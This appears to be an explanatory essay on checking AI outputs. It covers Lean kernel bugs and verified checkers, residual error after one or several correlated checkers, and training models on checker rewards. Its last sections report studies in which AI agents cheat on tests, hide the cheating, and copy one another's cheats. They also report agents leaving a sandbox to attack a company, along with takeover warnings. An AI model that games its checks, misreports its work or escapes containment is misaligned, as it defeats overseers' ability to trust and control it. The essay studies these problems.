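Lean's users guard against such bugs by running proofs through other checkers, but the false disproof also passed a week-old version of the main one, nanoda. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to two unrelated mistakes. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but a different bug let it accept what the proof had put there. The latest version of nanoda already had a fix for that bug and would have caught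 the error. Lean's developers fixed the kernel bug within an hour of the report.

This was the second kernel fix in a week. The release notes for Lean (2026) credit Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding the earlier bug. A specialised security model at OpenAI then found several more. AI had made these bugs much easier for people to find, whether to fix them or to exploit them.

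Lawrence Paulson, the creator of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design makes such bugs more likely. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that Lean's kernel contains complicated machinery that other systems build up from a few axioms outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had such bugs too, though few. He also doubted the value of second checkers, since he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further bugs that OpenAI's model had found. That partly answers Paulson, although those bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from a proof that someone had put forward.

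Agreement between two checkers protects well against accidental errors, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same proof. It protects less well against someone who can search for a proof that fools both. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reports that he has not seen an AI agent try this without a person asking it to. But he thought the risk serious enough to justify building a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability.

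Claude wrote the proof checker con-leche under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that everything it accepts holds in a model built from set theory. Unless set theory is inconsistent, con-leche's checking method can't accept a contradiction. However, Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the new checker's guarantee depends partly on the old one. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also make it give wrong results. To reduce this risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The two versions use different compilers, which are very unlikely to share a bug.

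On the day Alpöge released his proof, Lean's official kernel and lean4lean, an independent checker, accepted every file. Nanoda accepted the complete exported proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three. The process was not entirely automatic, because Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. The versions of con-leche and its Rust translation that came with Lean did not support one type of definition in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected it. By the next day, the communities counted both con-leche and its Rust translation among the checkers that had accepted the proof.

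Claude helped write the proof and con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The verdict depended on the results of several programs, none of which came from Anthropic. If it had depended on Claude's opinion of the argument, a shared blind spot would be a real concern. Anyone can repeat the fastest check in minutes on a computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

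### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

The absence of a paper actually made this case simpler. Most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary language, and if an AI system translates one into Lean, the kernel checks only the translation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how little this may reveal about the original. They asked GPT-6 Astra to put into Lean a proof that

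p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The statement is true, since p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). But the written proof they supplied used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the right factors. Lean accepted it, so the theorem is true, but the argument on the page is still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five, which makes it weaker. They conclude that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper, but they don't claim the paper is wrong. They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The theorem covers every possible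 text, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, so it doesn't show how often translation fails on ordinary papers.

Checking each written step separately helps, but only if each formal statement matches the step. *FaithSieve* (2026) notes that if a proof derives b from a, and then c from b, a formal proof that a implies c does not show that either step is valid. Translating steps into formal statements also causes false alarms. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check students' written proofs. The system rarely passed a flawed proof, but of 56 proofs that experts judged fully correct, it marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

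### Understanding the argument

Mathematicians learned from the certification that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not why. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the original files had any comments. The final argument takes up 6.6% of the proof, and the rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established mathematics that Mathlib did not yet include. Volunteers who tried to shorten the proof by deleting unused code could remove only about 8%, and their shortened version never compiled.

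Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that all six of the kernels he ran accepted the shorter version. He is also writing a guide for human readers, with help from several AI models. By 22 November, his draft had reached 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, but it did not prove any of them outright. Readers who want to understand those parts still have to read the Lean code.

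A proof that people can read may still be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One specialist had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, Torres reports, people using AI models had found apparent problems in it. Anyone could follow Masullo's reasoning and look for mistakes, but nobody could yet say that it worked, whereas Alpöge's proof was known to work but was hard to follow.

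Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving, so mathematicians still have to decide which results are good. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich notes in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify even that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

### Proofs about programs and the physical world

Formal proof is appealing beyond mathematics because a proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, including those no tester would think to try. As long as the specification is right and the checker is sound, the proof holds even if the system that wrote the program was careless or trying to deceive. For this reason, de Moura calls the kernel "AI safety infrastructure" in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*. People would also have much less to read. For the Riemann hypothesis, they could concentrate on twenty lines of statement instead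 of 17 million lines of proof.

Software rarely has a specification as clear and complete as that. In April 2026 the programmer who blogs as kirancodes tested lean-zip, a compression program with a proof of correctness in Lean, by feeding it many malformed files. One fault was in the program itself. A ZIP file includes the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip used this number without checking it, so a small malicious file could stop the program from working. The proof did not cover this part of the program because nobody had specified what should happen when the number was absurd.

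The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that Lean programs need to run. When given the largest possible size, the runtime's calculation overflowed, so it set aside 23 bytes of memory and then tried to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. The proof had assumed that the runtime worked. Neither bug made the proof invalid, but a user who took "proved correct" to mean "safe to open any file" would have been wrong.

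Developers can prove some parts of a program and test the rest. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete web application built this way. Lean checks proofs of a few of the application's properties every time the code builds, while ordinary test suites check the behaviour of the server and the web pages. The developer says such an application can be "partly" correct by construction.

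A proof about a physical system also depends on a model of the world. A train moving at speed v with a constant deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Suppose engineers prove that a signalling system always leaves at least 600 metres clear in front of any train, and that no train exceeds 30 metres per second. If the brakes slow a train by at least 1 metre per second every second, it stops within 450 metres, and a proof assistant can confirm that it never reaches an obstacle ahead. If wet leaves on the track halve the deceleration, the train needs 900 metres. It can then hit the obstacle even though every step of the proof is valid, because the assumption about braking was false.

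The engineers could prove a stronger theorem that allows for wet leaves, but this would require longer gaps between trains. They would still have to measure how slippery real track can get, and someone would have to decide how rare a condition must be before it can be ignored.

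## How much error remains after a check

A proof assistant almost never accepts a false claim that has been formalized correctly. Web searches, test suites and AI reviewers let wrong outputs through more often. How much error remains depends on the generator as well as the checker.

### One checker on easy and hard work

Let p be the share of outputs that are correct before the check, t the chance that the checker accepts a correct output, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Correct outputs that pass then make up a share pt of the total, and wrong outputs that pass make up (1 − p)f. The residual error, or wrong share of accepted outputs, is

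(1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table follows 1,000 outputs through a checker with t = 0.95 and f = 0.2.

| | Easy work (p = 0.9) | Hard work (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 900 | 300 |
| Correct outputs that pass | 855 | 285 |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 700 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 20 | 140 |
| Residual error | 2.3% | 33% |

On easy work, a company might reasonably let this checker replace the person who inspects each output. On hard work, a third of the outputs the same checker accepts are wrong, because there are seven times as many errors to catch. A trial on an equal mix of the two would give a residual error of 12%, which overstates the error on easy work and understates it on hard work.

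When an output passes the check, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of t/f, which is 4.75 here. The odds improve from 9:1 to about 43:1 on easy work, and from 3:7 to about 2:1 on hard work. To reduce the residual error to 1%, the checker could let through at most 8.6% of wrong outputs on easy work and 0.4% on hard work.

Real checkers can be worse than this one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which collects published error rates, lists a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Those rates would leave a residual error of 4% at p = 0.9 and 48% at p = 0.3.

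The example also uses the same t for both kinds of work, which probably overstates the checker's performance on hard work. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check each other's answers without tools, and the models accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder. A checking model often solved the problem itself and compared the results, so its own mistake could make a correct answer look wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections of correct answers involved such a mistake. The formula also leaves out errors in claims that the checker never tests.

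### Retrying until something passes

When a checker rejects an output, the system can have the generator try again. Suppose the attempts at one hard task are independent, each with p = 0.3, and the checker is the one in the table. Each attempt passes with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f, or 42.5%. An attempt that passes has a 33% chance of being wrong, whether it was the first or the tenth. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of delivering a correct answer with N attempts as

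(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

This rises towards pt/s, which is 67% here, and never exceeds it.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 14.0% | 57.5% |
| 3 | 54.3% | 26.7% | 19.0% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 30.9% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 66.8% | 32.8% | 0.4% |

Retrying gives the user an answer more often, but a third of the answers are still wrong. The system reaches this limit quickly. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that it takes an average of 1/s attempts for one to pass, which is about 2.4 here. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared the predicted limit with real retries for 144 pairings of small open models. The measured gains matched the prediction more closely with ten attempts than with three.

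The limit matters most for anyone hoping that a cheap model with many attempts can match an expensive one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model, used the original tests as the checker, and then ran much larger test suites to find which accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to sort a list of number words but dropped the repeats, much like the faulty quicksort.

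Programs that passed the check were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single unchecked attempt, so no number of retries could have let them match GPT-4o.

Across a set of tasks, retrying can raise the share of accepted programs that are wrong, because the generator finishes most easy tasks early and later attempts are mostly on hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Each attempt has an 87% chance of being correct on an easy task and a 13% chance on a hard one, and the tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These figures imply that 16% of programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% of those accepted on the second. With unlimited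 retries, 28% of all accepted programs would be wrong.

Whether a task is worth attempting depends on how the harm from a wrong program compares with the benefit of a correct one. With the same figures, an easy task is worth attempting unless the harm is more than 27 times the benefit. For a hard task, the break-even point is only 0.6 times the benefit. In the experiments, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even with no penalty for making more attempts.

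Iyengar's October 2026 paper uses public data from 26 models and seven benchmarks to refine this work, partly by examining how much difficulty varies between problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

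The system also has to identify a correct answer among those it produces. With thousands of attempts, the same model produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

Iyengar uses a small sample with known answers to estimate how the generator and checker behave, then decides how many attempts and checks to run. On new tasks, the resulting plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available choice, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. Sometimes the best plan was not to check. When a coding agent had only one attempt at each problem, filtering its work through an AI checker cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct fixes and there was no other attempt to use instead.

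This limit does not apply when the checker scores each attempt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The limit then depends on how many top-scoring attempts are correct. In Iyengar's data, this method gave 86–93% correct answers on MATH-500, compared with about 81% using AI judges that only accept or reject. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43%, worse than a single judge.

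Attempts are also no longer independent if the generator receives feedback on why the last one failed. An error message from a test can raise p on the next attempt, but it may also raise f if the generator fixes only what the test detected.

### Adding more checkers

A system can also require each output to pass several checks. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same error 1% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the joint rate is

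f² + ρf(1 − f)

If two checkers each miss 10% of wrong answers, and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, both miss 5.5% of wrong answers (0.01 + 0.045). On hard work where 30% of answers are right before checking (p = 0.3), and assuming no false alarms, 19% of the answers that one such checker accepts are still wrong. Adding the second would cut this to 2% if the two were independent, but only to 11% with the correlation.

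*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) extends the calculation to longer chains. More convincing errors are more likely to get past the first checker, so each later checker faces a harder set of errors than the one before it. The table assumes that half the outputs are correct, that each checker misses 30% of errors on average, and that there are no false alarms.

| Checkers | Residual error if independent | Residual error with correlation 0.3 |
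|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

With five checkers, assuming that their errors are independent understates the residual error by a factor of 20. If 10% of errors get past every checker of a given kind, the residual error can't fall below 9%, however many of those checkers the system adds. Extra checkers also reject more correct outputs. In one of Han's examples, the share of accepted outputs that were correct peaked at 79% with five checkers and fell to 62% with twenty, because the most convincing errors kept passing while more correct outputs were rejected. These results come from mathematics and simulated data, so they show the possible effects of correlation but don't measure how strong it is in practice.

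*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged how the sentences in each pair relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine votes carried as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes.

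All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Their majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single model scored 71.8%. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 MATH-500 problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. Faults in the answer key or the automatic grading may explain some of these cases, since they would make every model look wrong. The models were also answering questions, not checking answers, so the result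 is only indirect evidence about checkers.

The problem remains when only a majority of checkers, rather than all of them, must accept an answer. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen AI judge with the majority of nine verdicts from a pool of eight judges. On MATH-500, the majority accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7%, and 95.5% of correct ones, up from 93.1%, so the ratio of correct to wrong acceptance rates (t/f) fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting often confirmed the mistake. On GPQA, where fewer wrong answers were accepted by most judges, using nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points.

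### Checkers from different model families

Han recommends varying the checkers' model family or source of evidence instead of adding more of the same checkers. Changing the family helps somewhat. On a mixed set of questions, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families.

Lu and colleagues tested checking with 37 open models on nine benchmarks. Models gained most from a checker in another model family, less from one in their own family, and least from checking themselves. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or a closely related model. They may also have had less to gain from another round of self-checking, since 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers already showed signs of it.

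*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, March 2026) tests a method that takes less computation than asking the checking model for a verdict. The checking model processes the question and the generator's answer, and software records the probability the model assigns to each word of the answer. A low probability suggests an error. The method's score is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

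On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this method averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. The checking model didn't have to be much better than the generator. One of the best results, 0.90, came from two models of the same size from different families.

The method was less reliable on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce a fact instead of choosing from a list. Checkers that were much more accurate than the generator had an average score of 0.78, and those of similar accuracy averaged 0.59. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, the score was 0.42, worse than guessing, even though Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps that the two models share.

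On grade-school maths problems, the method scored only 0.62. The score was 0.90 when the checking model solved each problem itself and the two answers were compared, but this took more computation. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models may score quite differently.

Models from different families can still make the same mistake if they use the same evidence, such as the same false web page. In that case, checking a different source may help more than adding another model.

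### Measuring f on the generator's own errors

The value of f depends on which errors the checker has to catch, so it can change when the generator changes. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Stronger models' mistakes were harder to spot because these models tended to carry an early mistake consistently through to the end, whereas weaker models often contradicted themselves.

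Fixed tests also miss a larger share of a stronger model's errors. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, according to Iyengar. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, because a stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs to begin with. If GPT-4o solved 85% of the tasks and Vicuna-7B solved 10%, for example, about 5% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna-7B's.

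But a better generator does not always reduce the residual error. Suppose a company replaces a generator that is right 50% of the time with one that is right 70% of the time, and f rises from 0.32 to 0.83, as in the Qwen example. With t = 0.95, the residual error increases from 25% to 27%. If the company kept using the old value of f, it would expect 13%.

Checkers that give scores can sometimes avoid this. At a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 scoring models in Iyengar's data accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from its 8-billion-parameter version. After Iyengar reset the passing score for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the number fell to 9 of 19, no more than chance would produce. A test suite that only passes or fails answers has no score to adjust, so someone has to write better tests. The value of f can also change if a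 developer trains the generator to satisfy the checker.

Planted errors are convenient for measuring f but may be easier to catch than real ones. One scoring model listed in *Checking the Checkers* accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers, which researchers had made by corrupting other solutions. Han cites a 2025 study by Ken Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

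The same caution applies to the *DeepFact* test. The checker that examined one claim at a time accepted 88% of supported claims and, by calculation, a little over a fifth of unsupported ones. If 90% of a report's claims were supported, those rates would leave about 3% of accepted claims unsupported, compared with 14% in the test. But about half the unsupported sentences in the test contained planted errors, so the figure for a real report could be higher.

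To measure f properly, someone has to collect the generator's real outputs, find the wrong ones and count how many the checker accepts. Finding the wrong outputs requires a more reliable method than the checker. For HumanEval, a larger test suite was enough, but much other work needs an expert. A company that no longer has people inspect every output may therefore still need them to check a new sample of outputs each time it changes the generator.

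The same sample can indicate whether repeated checks would help. Han shows that running the checker twice on each wrong output is enough to estimate the correlation between its misses. Finding errors it never catches takes many more runs. In a simulation with five runs per error, errors that always passed looked almost the same as errors that passed 97% of the time, and it took 50 runs to tell them apart.

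## What happens when models are trained to pass the check

In the loops described so far, the system tries again when the checker rejects an output, but the generator does not change. When a developer uses the checker's verdict as a training reward, the generator produces more of the kinds of output that the checker accepts, including those it accepts wrongly.

### From a verdict to a reward

In each step of reinforcement learning, the usual method, the model writes several answers to one prompt, the checker scores them, and the software adjusts the model's weights slightly to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Suppose the checker scores one of four answers 1 and the other three 0. The average is 0.25, so the accepted answer gets a training signal of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. The model therefore learns to produce more answers like the accepted one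 even if it was a false pass, and fewer like the rejected ones even if one of them was correct.

Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so training aims to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the checker's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π₀ is the original model. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original's, and a larger β penalizes that movement more. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

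With scores of 0 or 1 and a small β, this nearly eliminates rejected answers and keeps accepted ones in their original proportions. On the hard work in the previous section, correct answers that were accepted made up 28.5% of outputs, and wrong answers that were accepted made up 14%. Ideal training on such a task would raise the pass rate from 42.5% to almost 100%, but the true success rate only from 30% to 67%.

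Real training can have worse results, because models learn habits that carry over between tasks. A model usually has to work out each correct answer separately, but one habit that fools the checker may earn rewards on thousands of tasks. On tasks the model can't solve, only false passes earn rewards.

### Rewarding facts that a search can confirm

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first posted in August 2025, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to write long factual answers. Their checker, VeriScore, tests each claim in an answer against Google results. They cut its running time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds so that it could supply rewards during training, in place of the people who would otherwise rate the answers.

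For answers in the required format, the full reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

where T is the number of claims and F the number that the search supports. The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise, so the third term rewards relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms count.

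The table gives averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o, which took no part in the training, picked the winners in the last column.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
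| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 percentage points, but the answers won only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a reward for detail improved both precision and detail, but the win rate fell further, to 36.9%. The model had learned to add true, general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, it answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by identifying him as an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The checker could be right about every one of those claims and still miss the problem, because it didn't test whether they answered the question.

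Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also warn that a precision reward tends to shorten answers, because a model can avoid errors by making fewer claims. In their table, however, the answers became more detailed. The formula may explain this, because it divides the number of correct claims by the total number of claims plus one. If every claim is correct, an answer with one claim scores 0.5 and an answer with nine scores 0.9.

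Replacing the detail term with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept a 23.1-point gain in precision, though nearly a third of the claims were still unsupported. Giving detail a heavy weight brought the padding back, even with the relevance term included. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues consider the fourth and fifth rows of the table both reasonable, depending on whether one prefers accurate, focused answers or more detailed ones. The checker can score either kind of answer, but a person has to decide which to favor when setting the weights λ and μ.

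### One contradiction and the reward is zero

Two months later, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested a coarser reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their system retrieves passages from web pages saved before training, and a model compares the whole answer with them. The answer scores 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Using the open model Qwen3-8B, they compared this reward with a graded one based on VeriScore.

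| | Original model | Graded reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Incorrect answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (general requests, AI judge) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten tests of other abilities | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The ten tests include AlpacaEval and cover reasoning, coding, knowledge and following instructions. Scores on most of them stayed about the same or rose slightly with the all-or-nothing reward, but the model's AlpacaEval score fell 12.5 points with the graded reward.

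A graded score rewards small differences, some of which come from style or from noise in the checker. At β = 0.001, the ideal solution above would multiply the relative odds of two answers by about 22,000 for a score difference of only 0.01. Training stops far short of that ideal but pushes in the same direction. When Chen, Asai and colleagues removed partial credit by turning the VeriScore result into a pass or fail at 50%, general quality still suffered, so judging the answer as a whole seems to matter too.

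On biographies, the newly trained model made 13.6 claims per answer instead of 30.0. The claims it dropped were mostly false, and the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always gets the full reward, and a model that always said it would score perfectly. The drift penalty discourages this by keeping correct answers and "I don't know" replies in their original proportion to each other. Suppose the checker catches every wrong answer. If the original model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, says "I don't know" 2% of the time and is otherwise wrong, ideal training makes it correct about 98% of the time. On a question where it starts at 3% correct and 7% "I don't know", it ends up saying "I don't know" 70% of the time.

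On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. When both models had to guess, the trained one did as well as the original, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

The model could still game this reward by writing very short, uninformative answers when the penalty was too weak. Raising the penalty's strength, β, from 0.001 to 0.003 stopped this. The best value depends on the model, since Chen, Asai and colleagues used 0.003 for a 4-billion-parameter model but 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter one in the table. They describe no relevance term for the graded reward they tested, so their comparison doesn't show that all-or-nothing scoring beats the best version from the earlier study.

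Both of these rewards score the answer but not the reasoning that leads to it. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found that models heavily trained on reasoning problems made more false statements on three benchmarks than models without such heavy training. The reward in this training usually depends only on the final answer. In 200 cases where DeepSeek-R1 was wrong and the related model DeepSeek-V3 was right, most of R1's errors came from faulty reasoning steps. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Li and Ng propose a reward that scores each step +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. They report fewer false statements and better results in mathematics.

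### How often agents game their checks

The model that padded its answers broke no instruction, but AI agents also cheat in ways their instructions forbid. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they passed only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to.

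Other audits have found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites a 0.3% figure from NIST, the US standards agency, for logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its software flagged, which removes false alarms but does not find cases the software missed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its results lower bounds for the same reason. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

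A checker's false passes can also affect agents that have had no further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reported 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the test, or break its instructions to pass. When working alone, 7% of agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after being told in one added sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in a team setting cheated.

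Vaid then let agents see their teammates' work. When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats also cheated. Cheating can therefore spread through a team even when the checker rarely passes a cheat, if team members can read the rejected work.

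The habit of cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

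These rates measure how agents respond when honest work can't pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary programming. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers more ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives other rates from the tracker, including 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8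 Flash. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but they clearly cheat less than the worst ones. Gray Swan funds the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In lectures in Toronto that November, he warned of a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. In the same interview, he discussed plans for keeping such systems under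 control, including fixing reward hacking and building better graders.

Some evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond benchmark scores. Faisal describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model took forbidden actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models, although AISI had switched off some of the model's safeguards for the test. A low rate of cheating may not be reassuring either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's concern that more capable models could cheat in ways that are more harmful and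 harder to detect.

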